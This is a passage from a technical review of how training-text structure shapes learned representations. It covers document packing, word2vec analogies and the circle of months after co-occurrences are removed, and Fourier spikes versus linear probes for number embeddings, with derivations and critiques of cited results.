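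Their explanation is that a model with the relevant facts in front of it has less need to store them in its parameters. They prove that a longer context can reduce the amount of information the parameters must hold for a given level of error. The proof relies on a model's ability to ignore extra text, and it shows that storing less is possible, not that training will lead to it. More direct evidence comes from a fine-tuning experiment in which Uzunoglu and colleagues gave models eight documents with each training question and varied how many were from the question's field. Training with a larger number of relevant documents improved the answers when the test included helpful documents and made them worse when it included none. Since the total number of documents stayed the same, the effect came from their content.

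The best sequence length for training also depends on what is measured. In *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?*, Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 100 million words and found that short sequences were enough for grammar, while longer ones helped with analogies between word forms.

### When the other documents are relevant

The argument for document masks depends on the packed documents being unrelated. Zhao and colleagues also packed similar documents together without a mask. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, this scored higher than masking, at 14.5% versus 12.6% for the longer sequences.

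In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) studied this in models that had to answer from memory. They further trained Google's Gemma 2 2B on the HotpotQA articles, either one at a time or in packs drawn from the articles listed for the same question. Packs of two raised accuracy from 58.6% to 63.7%. Packs of ten lowered it to 57.7%, and the model much more often made up the contents of the articles it recalled.

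Prato and colleagues conclude that the benefit of packing disappears when a mask separates the documents, which is nearly right. A batch of packed sequences contains twice as many documents, so the fair comparison is with single documents in a batch twice as large. Compared this way, packing raises accuracy by 3.7 and 6.6 percentage points at the two batch sizes they tested, but by only 1.1 points at both sizes with the mask. Most of the gain therefore depends on the connection between documents. Here packing supplies a co-occurrence that the separate articles lack, since two articles in one sequence are likely to be relevant to the same question. The pairs have to vary, however, because accuracy fell to 57.0%, below training on single articles, when the same packs were reused in every pass through the data.

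Some developers of long-context models allow attention between documents and mark the boundaries instead. In *From 128K to 4M* (2025), removing the boundary markers lowered the score on a long-context test from 80.2 to 79.2.

### Changes inside the network

Most of these comparisons report only benchmark scores, but a few examine the models' internals. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that with a growing window, attention is concentrated on fewer tokens, and the tendency to attend to the first token appears later and stays weaker. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared the size of the training updates in the attention layers and the feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and are associated with stored facts in earlier work. With longer windows, the attention layers accounted for a larger share of the updating.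 This fits their explanation, although the size of an update is only an indirect measure of what a layer has learned.

There is less evidence about individual features. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a language model's hidden states into thousands of features, and estimates how long each one stays active as the text continues. Lengthening the autoencoder's training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median persistence only from 0.122 to 0.151. But the language model was the same throughout, so this result is about the autoencoder. A language model pretrained on 32-token windows might still have quite different features.

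## Word analogies and months after their direct co-occurrences are removed

Shuffling and context truncation disturb a whole text. A much narrower edit removes only the co-occurrences within a small group of words, such as "king" with "queen" or March with April. Word analogies and the circle of months mostly survive this edit in the model's vectors, so a model can learn most of how these words are related without passages that mention them together. Mathematical analysis can explain why.

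### Analogies without their word pairs

In 2013, the developers of word2vec showed that arithmetic on its vectors can solve analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Likewise, "Paris" minus "France" plus "Germany" is close to "Berlin". Phrases like "the king and queen" and "Berlin, the capital of Germany" are common, so they are an obvious possible source of this ability.

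Chiang and colleagues tested the idea on 26 relations from two standard collections of analogies, Google and BATS. They applied the deletions and replacements described earlier to 132 million sentences from the web, targeting either the pairs in a relation or any two words from it, and trained a new word2vec model on each version. They counted an answer as correct only if the expected word was closer to the calculated point than any other word in the vocabulary, except the three in the question.

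| Correct answers (%) | Original text | Pairs deleted | Pairs replaced | Any two words deleted | Any two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, average of 6 relations | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| BATS, average of 20 relations | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
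| Opposites (before, after) | 27.6 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 35.1 |

Chiang and colleagues call the damage marginal, which is fair for most relations, but the number of correct answers about world capitals fell by more than a third. Replacement sentences barely helped, so the loss can't be due mainly to the words becoming rarer. Given Australia, Canberra and Spain, the model trained without the pairs ranked Barcelona and Valencia highest and Madrid fifth. The remaining text was evidently enough for the model to identify large Spanish cities, but it was less able to pick out the capital.

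The strictest edit, deleting every sentence with any two words from the list, unexpectedly raised the score for opposites on Wikipedia from 29.4% to 44.6%. One possible explanation is that the listed words then never share a sentence with one another, which may set them apart from the rest of the vocabulary and leave fewer plausible answers. Deletion produces strong negative associations, as the calculation with the invented corpus showed, and a model can learn from those too.

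### What an analogy score measures

A high analogy score doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors encode a relation as a direction. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split the score into parts. Suppose the question is "France is to Paris as China is to what?" Write $a$ and $a^*$ for the vectors of France and Paris, and $b$ and $b^*$ for those of China and Beijing. Apart from a scaling factor, the score of the correct answer is

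$$(b + a^* - a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + (a^*-a)\cdot(b^*-b) + (a^*-a)\cdot b$$

The first term measures only how similar China and Beijing are. The middle term measures whether the step from France to Paris is parallel to the step from China to Beijing, which is what the test is meant to detect. The last term doesn't depend on the answer. In a widely used set of word2vec vectors, the first term was much larger than the other two. The rule against answering with a word from the question also matters a lot, because without it the answer would usually be "China".

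Parallel steps can also be misleading. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the step from France to Beijing is roughly parallel to the step from China to Paris, although both pairs are wrong. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the steps between true pairs with those between shuffled pairs from the same relation. Their score is 0.5 if true pairs are no more parallel than shuffled ones and 1 if the two are perfectly separable. By this measure, several popular sets of word vectors do encode genuine relations, but the effect is weak. Fournier and Dunbar (2021) note in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* that the steps are closer to perpendicular than parallel, though more parallel than chance would predict.

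This weakens the conclusion from the deletion experiment. "King" and "queen" have many neighbours in common, so their vectors may stay close after the deletion, and that alone could keep the score high. Chiang and colleagues also plotted the countries and capitals along two main axes, and the plot looked much the same before and after the deletion. But it could also look that way if the countries and the capitals each stayed grouped together while some of the pairings were lost, as the answers for Spain suggest. Applying the shuffled-pair score to the retrained models would show how much of the relation itself survived.

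Fournier and Dunbar offer some independent evidence that analogies don't depend on direct co-occurrence. They examined a theory that "king" and "woman" together typically appear among the same words as "man" and "queen" together. Testing this requires passages where "king" and "woman" appear close together. In text8, a sample of 100 million characters from Wikipedia, only 16% of the required combinations occurred within a five-word window. Vectors trained on the same text with the same window nevertheless solved analogies about as well as expected.

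### Analogies from thousands of shared neighbours

Korchinski and colleagues explain this robustness with a simplified model of language. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female. Each attribute multiplies the frequency with which the word occurs near another word, independently of the other attributes. Since PMI is a logarithm, the multiplications become additions. "King" and "man" differ only in royalty, and so do "queen" and "woman", so for every context word $c$

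$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},c) - \mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},c) = \mathrm{PMI}(\text{queen},c) - \mathrm{PMI}(\text{woman},c)$$

"Throne", for example, is associated more strongly with "king" than with "man", and more strongly with "queen" than with "woman" by the same amount. If the vectors reproduce these strengths of association, the analogy "king minus man equals queen minus woman" holds.

The equation holds separately for every word in the vocabulary. Removing the direct link between "king" and "queen" changes one entry in each of their rows of the PMI table and leaves thousands of others unchanged. With $d$ attributes there are $2^d$ possible words, and each has one partner that differs from it only in gender. Removing all those pairs changes $2^d$ entries out of $2^{2d}$. If each of these entries is about 1 in size, the square root of the sum of their squares is $\sqrt{2^d}$. The strength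 of each attribute in the table grows faster, in proportion to $2^d$, so the missing pairs matter less as the vocabulary grows. For 12 attributes, the square root is 64, while the strength of each attribute is proportional to 4,096.

Korchinski and colleagues then removed the word pairs for each family of analogies from a real co-occurrence table built from Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Accuracy fell very little when the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions, but the analogies eventually failed with many more dimensions. The theory also explains this result, because removing the pairs adds weak, noisy patterns to the table, and vectors with few dimensions don't capture them.

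Real words don't fit the model exactly. "Bank" has several meanings, and attributes are often nested instead of independent (for example, only animals can be mammals). The Spanish example also shows a limit of the theory, because relatively few context words may reveal that Madrid is the capital once sentences containing both "Spain" and "Madrid" are gone.

### Why the months form a circle

For the months, the whole shape can be derived from co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues start from the table $M^{\star}$ introduced earlier, in which each entry is a pair's joint frequency minus the frequency expected by chance, divided by the average of the two. If two words co-occur three times as often as chance predicts, their entry is 1, close to their PMI of 1.1 (using natural logarithms). The two measures nearly agree for weak associations, but for very strong ones PMI keeps growing while $M^{\star}$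 stays between −2 and 2. This bound makes $M^{\star}$ easier to approximate by least squares, since no single entry can dominate the fit.

Training word2vec is approximately equivalent to finding vectors whose dot products reproduce this table as closely as possible. The solution uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns a number to every word so that multiplying the table by this list of numbers only rescales it, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue. With $d$ dimensions, the best fit keeps the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring their signs. If $\phi_\mu(i)$ is the number that eigenvector $\mu$ assigns to word $i$, and $\lambda_\mu$ is its eigenvalue, then the word's coordinate along axis $\mu$ is

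$$W_{i\mu} = \sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}\;\phi_\mu(i)$$

Now take only the 12 months, numbered 0 to 11, and suppose that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February are then as closely associated as November and December. Write $C(d)$ for the value at a distance of $d$ months. Because the year wraps around, $C(d) = C(12-d)$. To find the eigenvectors, try a wave that completes $k$ cycles per year and multiply the table by it:

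$$\sum_{j=0}^{11} C(j-i)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12} = \left[\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12}$$

Substituting $j = i + d$ and expanding the cosine of the sum turns the left side into the right. The sine terms cancel because $C$ is the same $d$ months ahead and $d$ months back, while the sines have opposite signs. The result is the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. The same calculation shows that a sine wave is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

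Suppose the association falls off smoothly with distance. The slowest wave, with $k=1$, then has the largest eigenvalue apart from the constant pattern, which gives every month the same coordinate and disappears when the vectors are centred on their average. The two leading coordinates of month $j$ are

$$\sqrt{\lambda_1/6}\,\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\;\sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right)$$

The 12 months are points on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order. The waves with $k=2$ are weaker and complete two cycles a year. Adding one of them as a third axis bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle.

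*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tested on text8 the assumption that the association between two months depends only on the distance between them. The average association at each distance explained 87% of the variation among pairs of months. The symmetry is only approximate, since the first four eigenvalues were 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76, and perfect symmetry would give two pairs of equal values. The predicted positions still matched the calculated ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.35 for randomly relabelled months.

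The match depended partly on separating the month of May from the verb. "May" occurred about six times as often as the other months. Keeping only occurrences that looked like dates raised the similarity from 0.90 to 0.96. Karkada and colleagues leave May out when calculating the axes for their Wikipedia vectors.

Years have a beginning and an end in the data, so the same reasoning gives an open curve instead of a circle. In the Wikipedia vectors, this curve has kinks around the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the many articles about those years, which break the rule that how often two years co-occur depends only on the distance between them.

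### Removing the links between months

The months still formed a circle in the correct order after Karkada and colleagues removed the associations among them, although the derivation uses only those associations. The researchers started with a table of associations among the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, based on counts over 2.72 billion words of text. They set all the month-month entries to zero and calculated vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The dot products of the months' vectors still came close to the original month-month associations.

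The missing information must have come from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August than with December. To test whether such words are enough, Karkada and colleagues reduced the table to the 12 months and 10 highly seasonal words, again with zeros between the months. The months returned to their correct order, but not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. Extra words therefore help only if their associations vary with the time of year.

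The researchers chose the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors followed the cycle of the months. The test therefore shows that such words can reproduce the months' circle, but gives little evidence of how much ordinary words contribute. Adding more words drawn at random from the vocabulary also improved the reconstruction, though more slowly than adding seasonal words and with a larger remaining error. Weak seasonal signals therefore seem to be spread widely through the vocabulary.

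Storan and colleagues did nearly the reverse for a different purpose. They calculated their circle from the 12-by-12 table of months alone, without words like "ski" or "beach". Links among the months are therefore enough to produce a circle. Links between months and other words are also enough, so the two signals are redundant.

### A hidden variable that many words share

Karkada and colleagues explain the robustness by treating the time of year as a latent variable, one that affects which words appear but that the text need not state. Let $t$ be the time of year and $t_i$ the time when word $i$ is most common. The word's frequency varies over the year as

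$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1 + g(t-t_i)]$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. Suppose also that once the time of year is fixed, the words occur independently of one another. The joint frequency is then the average of $P(i\mid t)P(j\mid t)$ over the year. The terms with a single $g$ average out, leaving

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,[1 + K(t_i-t_j)]$$

with $K$ the average over the year of the product of the two seasonal curves. The association between two words thus depends only on how far apart their seasons are. "Ski" and "snow" obey the same rule as March and April, so the months are just 12 members of a much larger circle of seasonal words.

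The eigenvalue of the once-a-year wave is a sum over all those words, so it grows in proportion to their number, $N$, if they are spread evenly over the year. The edit stays the same size because it always covers the 144 entries between the 12 months. A standard result about eigenvectors limits how much the edit can change the wave by comparing the norm of the removed block, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, with the gap between the seasonal eigenvalue and its neighbours.

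Take invented values of 6 for the norm and 50 for the gap. To a first approximation, the shift in the months' coordinates, relative to their size, is at most

$$\frac{\text{norm of the removed block}}{\text{eigenvalue gap}} = \frac{6}{50} = 12\%$$

With twice as many seasonal words, the gap would be about 100 and the shift at most 6%. If the symmetry is exact, the removed associations form the same wave as the eigenvector, so removing them shrinks the circle slightly without distorting it or changing the order of the months.

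Real text also has topics unrelated to the seasons, so Karkada and colleagues combine the seasonal variable with the yes-or-no attributes from the theory of analogies. In the combined model the two kinds of structure have separate eigenvectors, so the circle remains. This result assumes that the seasons and the other attributes affect co-occurrence independently, which can't be strictly true, since Christmas, for example, is both seasonal and religious.

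### The role of embedding dimension

The circle's survival also depends on the vectors having far fewer dimensions than there are words. With as many dimensions as words, the model can reproduce the edited table exactly, including the zeros between the months. Four words are enough to see how this works. Suppose "ski" has a value of 1 with January and −1 with July, "beach" has the opposite values, and all other entries are zero:

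| | January | July | ski | beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **July** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **ski** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **beach** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One eigenvector of this table is ½(1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 2. A one-dimensional embedding that keeps only this eigenvector puts January and "ski" at about 0.71 and July and "beach" at about −0.71. The product of the January and July embeddings is −0.5, although their entry in the table is zero. The model has too few dimensions to fit the zero, and its approximation correctly places the two months at opposite ends of the year.

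The other nonzero eigenvalue is −2, with eigenvector ½(1, −1, −1, 1). Including it adds 0.5 to the fitted value for January and July, which brings that value to exactly zero. The model's predictions about pairs of months then no longer show the seasonal relationship. The circle in the full table must also disappear if the embedding has enough dimensions.

However, only the product of a word vector and a context vector has to match the table. For a negative eigenvalue, the two have opposite signs, so the products can cancel. The product of two word vectors uses the same sign twice, so in the example the product for January and July goes from −0.5 to −1, and the two months remain opposite. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the word vectors reproduce the table with its negative eigenvalues made positive. At full dimension, the circle therefore has to vanish from the model's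 fitted associations, but not necessarily from the arrangement of its word vectors. Analogies break down at high dimension, which suggests that the arrangement can deteriorate too, though for a different reason, as noisy eigenvectors accumulate.

### Zeros compared with deleted sentences

The zeros in the months experiment represent independence, not actual deletion, which would give each pair of months an entry of −2.

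The general bound is much weaker for that harsher edit. A 12-by-12 block filled with −2 has a norm of 24, which is 48% of the invented gap of 50. But the bound probably overestimates the effect here. Every entry in the block is −2 and the 12 values of a once-a-year wave add up to zero, so multiplying the block by the wave gives zero. The −2s push all the months apart equally, without favouring any order, so the circle could well survive.

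Deleting actual sentences would do damage that neither version of the table includes. A sentence such as "The ski season runs from December to March" links two months, but it also links both of them to "ski". Deleting it weakens the associations that are supposed to replace the missing ones. The analogy experiments did delete real sentences, and the substantial loss for world capitals suggests the months could be affected too.

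### Beyond word embeddings

In an October 2026 paper, Storan and colleagues extend the theory from calendars to other symmetries. If a set of transformations rearranges a group of words without changing their associations, those transformations largely determine the shape the word vectors can take. For months, the transformation is a shift along the calendar. For chords, it can be moving every chord up by the same interval or exchanging major and minor chords in a mirror-like pattern.

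They tested the chords on 371 Bach chorales. These two kinds of transformation accounted for 82% of the variation in how strongly the 24 major and minor chords were associated. Along the leading axes, the chords formed the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, and their predicted positions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the calculated ones. A small transformer trained on chord sequences arranged the chords in much the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.91.

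Their astronomical example bears more directly on which part of the training text is responsible. Earlier research had found that large language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found a weaker version of this sphere in word vectors calculated from four stargazing guides totalling 131,000 tokens. In text8, an encyclopedia text about 130 times as large, the associations between the same names had essentially no relation to their positions in the sky. Stargazing guides describe neighbouring objects together, while many of the names have other meanings in an encyclopedia.

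This is suggestive, but the researchers chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their co-occurrences matched the sky, so we should expect some agreement. They also didn't train a language model without such guides. They note that their theorems apply to word embeddings, and that the extension to large language models rests on observed similarities.

The month experiment likewise doesn't show whether a transformer would still form the circle without the month pairs. Karkada and colleagues removed the pairs only from the co-occurrence table used to build their word embeddings. They found the circle in Gemma 2 2B, but they had not altered its training text. A transformer can also learn from word order and longer passages, and its hidden states depend on context. In Gemma, for example, May is out of place when it appears alone but moves towards its proper position on the circle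 after the words "The month of the year is".

Retraining a language model on text packed so that each segment contains at most one month name could test the explanation more directly. The model could then never use one month to help predict another, but each month would still appear near seasonal words such as "ski" or "beach". Replacing each month name with a random one would be a poor substitute, because it would also break the link between the months and the seasonal words. Training a model each way would show whether those words are enough to produce the circle in a transformer.

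## Numbers: frequency alone gives the spectrum but not the usable structure

Nobody has yet retrained a transformer to test the circle of months, but such experiments exist for numbers. In many language models, the embeddings of numbers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which could be a sign that the model has learned something about digits. Fu and colleagues measured these patterns with a frequency spectrum and a linear probe in models trained on altered text. The spectrum had peaks under every alteration that preserved how often each number appeared. Every alteration made the probe worse at reading off a number's last digit, and it lost this ability entirely when the text preserved only how often each number appeared.

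The models had about 300 million parameters and trained on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Llama 3's tokenizer makes each whole number from 0 to 999 a single token, so each number has one embedding, a list of 1,024 values. The models used the same embedding table to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens (tied embeddings).

Tokenizers of this type cut longer numbers into pieces of up to three digits, starting from the left. *Benford's Curse* (2025) gives the example of 2718281, which becomes 271, 828 and 1. The year 1999 becomes 199 and 9. Many of the "numbers" in the training text are therefore fragments of longer ones, which affects what some of the perturbations remove.

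### Fourier spikes

To look for repeating patterns, one can put the embeddings in numerical order, from $e(0)$ to $e(N-1)$, and compare them with waves of different frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform does this for each frequency $\nu$, measured in cycles per number:

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \bigl[\cos(2\pi\nu n) - i\sin(2\pi\nu n)\bigr]\,e(n)$$

The bracket combines a cosine and a sine wave in one complex number, written $e^{-2\pi i\nu n}$ for short. If some entries of the embeddings rise and fall every ten numbers, their products with a wave of frequency 1/10 add up instead of cancelling. The power $\|F_\nu\|^2$ then peaks at $\nu = 1/10$, which is a Fourier spike at period 10.

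A repeating pattern can have any shape, and building that shape may take faster waves that also fit a whole number of times into $T$ numbers. The total power at period $T$ includes all of them:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\|F_{\ell/T}\|^2$$

Interest in these spikes grew after *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found such patterns in trained transformers and linked them to how the models add. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues report that different model families develop equivalent wave-like patterns and that their number representations are largely interchangeable. However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 32B deviates from the pattern.

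Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including transformers, other modern designs and older word vectors such as GloVe. They found the same spikes in the frequencies of number tokens in the training text.

### Probing for the last digit

The other measurement is a linear probe that predicts $n \bmod T$, the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$, from the embedding of the number $n$. For $T=10$ this is the last digit, and for $T=2$ it is whether the number is even or odd. The $T$ remainders are equally common, so guessing is right $1/T$ of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, which makes results for different values of $T$ comparable. An accuracy of 55% gives a kappa of 50% for the last digit but only 10% for even or odd.

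Scoring on held-out numbers is especially important here because each embedding has 1,024 values and there are only 1,000 numbers. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) proves, for one kind of random data, that a linear classifier can fit all the training labels if there are at least as many dimensions as examples. The same probe found nothing in the embeddings of the model trained on resampled numbers, which is a useful check against overfitting.

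### Results on altered text

Fu and colleagues applied four of the perturbations described earlier: marginal resampling of the number tokens, swapping, context truncation and the packing limit. For swapping, if a training sequence contained 20 numbers, they replaced them in place with a random run of 20 from the stream of all the corpus's number tokens and left the words unchanged.

The packing limit left the text unchanged and used an attention mask to divide each sequence into segments with at most one, two or eight number tokens. No token could attend to another segment. Each boundary fell halfway through the text between two numbers, so each number kept some of the words on either side. Blocking attention only between numbers would not have been enough, because a word between two numbers could pick up information about the first in one layer and pass it to the second in the next. The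 researchers also restarted the position count in every segment and did not train the model to predict across boundaries.

The table shows how well the probe identified the last digit. The accuracies follow from kappa.

| Training text | $\kappa$ for the last digit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0% | 57.7% |
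| One number per segment | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% | 56.5% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% | 46.5% |
| Numbers swapped | 28.8% | 35.9% |
| Numbers resampled | about 0 | about 10% |

The Fourier spectra were nearly identical in all ten conditions, so no one could have told the original model from the one trained on random numbers by the spectrum alone.

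The text around a number and the other numbers in the same passage both raise the probe score. Swapping leaves the numbers in realistic sequences but among unrelated words, and it gives a lower score than even a two-token window, in which a token has at most one predecessor.

Resampling had to remove nearly everything that distinguishes one number from another, whatever the model's architecture. Suppose 37 and 73 are equally common. Swapping them throughout the resampled corpus would give an equally likely corpus, so a model can't learn any systematic difference between them. Their embeddings can differ only because of random initialization and chance associations in the corpus. Numbers with different frequencies can still get systematically different embeddings, because frequency is the only difference that resampling preserves.

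The scores also vary with $T$. With the original text, kappa was 96.1% for even and odd, 63.5% for the remainder after division by 5, and 34.9% for division by 4. It was near zero for 3, 7 and 9.

A number's last digit determines its remainder when divided by 5, so converting the last-digit probe's answers into remainders would be right at least 87% of the time. The probe trained directly on the remainders was right only 71% of the time. The information is evidently in the embeddings, but a linear probe for five classes has to put numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 8 in the same region. If the embeddings strongly separate odd from even numbers, those two groups lie far apart. A low probe score can therefore result from how the groups are arranged or from missing information.

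### Why round numbers are enough for the spikes

Writers use round numbers more often than other numbers of similar size. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, counted the number words from 1 to 99 in Google's collection of scanned books in six languages. Frequency falls roughly as the square of the number, but divisibility by some numbers raises it above this trend. In English, divisibility by 10 adds 1.13 to the logarithm of the frequency, divisibility by 5 adds 0.40, divisibility by 3 adds 0.13 and divisibility by 2 adds 0.12. Divisibility by 7 makes no difference.

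The preference for multiples of 10 could produce all three spikes by itself. Suppose that every multiple of 10 has a bonus of $h$ and that all other numbers are equal. For the numbers from 0 to 999, the transform has 100 nonzero terms, at $n = 0, 10, 20$ and so on. A wave with a frequency of 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 or 5/10 has the same value at each of these points, so the terms add up:

$$F_{\ell/10} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}}\sum_{m=0}^{99} h\,e^{-2\pi i \ell m} = \frac{100h}{\sqrt{1000}}$$

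The terms cancel at every frequency that isn't a multiple of 1/10. A wave with frequency 5/10 has a period of 2, and one with frequency 2/10 has a period of 5. A preference for multiples of 10 therefore creates spikes of equal height at periods 10, 5 and 2, but none at period 3, even if writers have no general preference for even numbers.

Frequency gets into the embeddings through the dot products with which a model scores possible next tokens. The model turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, average this over many contexts and obtain approximately

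$$\log p_n \approx e(n)\cdot \bar h - \text{constant}$$

where $p_n$ is the token's overall probability and $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. The approximation works if scores don't vary too much between contexts. To give common tokens a higher probability, the model has to store the logarithm of each token's frequency along one direction of its output vectors. In GPT-2, which also has tied embeddings, a linear regression on the embeddings accounts for 89% of the variation in the logarithm of the tokens' average predicted probability. Models learn this direction very early in training.

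Fu and colleagues' models use the same table for embeddings and output vectors. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that the task of scoring outputs largely determines such a shared table. They compared a version of OLMo-1B with a shared table to one with separate input and output tables. After a linear alignment, the shared table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output table and 0.53 with the separate input table.

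All the perturbations preserve the number frequencies, at least on average, so storing $\log p_n$, which peaks at the round numbers, is useful to every model. This explains why the spikes survive, but co-occurrence could also contribute to them in the original model.

### Why a spike is not enough for the probe

A Fourier spike measures the differences between groups of numbers and takes no account of the spread inside each group. To see this, group the numbers by their remainder $r$, and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of a group and $\mu$ the average of all the numbers. The waves in $\Phi_T$ repeat every $T$ numbers, so each wave has the same value for every number in a group. The sum over all the numbers then reduces to a sum over the group averages:

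$$F_{\ell/T} = \frac{\sqrt N}{T}\left(\mu_0 + \mu_1 w + \mu_2 w^2 + \dots + \mu_{T-1} w^{T-1}\right), \qquad w = e^{-2\pi i\ell/T}$$

All variation within the groups has dropped out. By Parseval's theorem, a Fourier transform preserves total power apart from a constant factor. Adding up the squared lengths for $\ell = 1$ to $T-1$ therefore gives

$$\Phi_T = N\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2 = N\,\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)$$

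Here $S_B$ is the between-class scatter matrix, and its trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)$, is the average squared distance of the group means from the overall mean. The formula requires $N$ to be a multiple of $T$, as it is when $N$ is 1,000 and $T$ is 2, 5 or 10.

A probe has to classify individual numbers, so it also matters how far they lie from their group's average. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* reports that the number 1 makes up 18.1% of all the whole numbers in the British National Corpus. The number 991 has the same last digit but is far rarer. Groups of numbers can differ slightly in average frequency while the frequencies of their members are spread over almost the whole range. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues' probe scored at chance on raw frequencies.

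They prove that even very high power at period $T$ need not help a linear probe. Their proof places each number on a line at

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\left\lfloor \frac{n}{T}\right\rfloor$$

For $T = 10$, the first term depends on the last digit and the second on the digits before it, so 347 has the value $7A + 34B$. Changing $B$ shifts the averages of all ten groups by the same amount, so it does not change $\Phi_{10}$. With $A = 1$ and 1,000 numbers, $\Phi_{10}$ is $1000 \times 99/12 = 8{,}250$ for any $B$.

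When $B = 0.01$, numbers ending in 0 lie between 0 and 0.99, numbers ending in 1 lie between 1 and 1.99, and so on. The groups don't overlap, so a linear probe can classify every number correctly.

Now let $B = 1$. The thousand numbers share the 109 positions from 0 to 108, and no two numbers at the same position have the same last digit. A probe must give all the numbers at one position the same label, so it can label at most one of them correctly. Its best possible accuracy is 109 out of 1,000, or 10.9%, although the power at period 10 is 100 times higher than at neighbouring frequencies.

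The formal proof uses larger values of $B$, which simplify the argument but leave hardly any visible spike. At $B = 10$ and $A = 1$, the formula gives the straight line $e(n) = n$, whose spectrum is smooth around period 10 even though $\Phi_{10}$ is still 8,250. High power at the right frequencies can therefore occur without a clear spike, but the case of $B = 1$ shows that a clear spike isn't enough for usable structure either.

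The two terms also have to lie along the same line, because scatter within groups is only a problem if a linear probe can't find a direction that avoids it. In an online summary, Fu and colleagues describe $A$ and $B$ as vectors on independent axes. In that case, a probe could ignore $B$'s axis and read the last digit from $A$'s without error.

### Can a probe succeed without a spike?

The same theorem includes a claim in the other direction, that if $\Phi_T$ is zero, no linear probe can do better than chance. This is too strong. Give the numbers from 0 to 5 the following one-dimensional embeddings:

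| $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e(n)$ | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The even numbers average $(-1-1+2)/3 = 0$, and so do the odd ones, so there is no power at period 2. But a threshold at −0.5, with "even" below it and "odd" above, classifies five of the six numbers correctly and misses only the number 4, which gives a kappa of 67%.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on deleting information from representations, proves that if all classes have the same average vector, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss function. This includes the logistic loss, the usual choice for probes. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic probe fitted to its optimum on such data gives every example the same score, even though other linear scores could still be informative.

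Logistic regression assigns each of the six numbers a 50% probability of being even. Moving towards the useful threshold would improve the predictions for 0 and 2, but the number 4 lies twice as far out on the wrong side, and its penalty cancels the gain. The theorem's claim therefore holds for a fully fitted logistic probe on the data used to fit it, but not for every linear classifier. None of the trained models had zero power at periods 2, 5 or 10, so the error doesn't affect the experimental results.

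### The same text in other architectures

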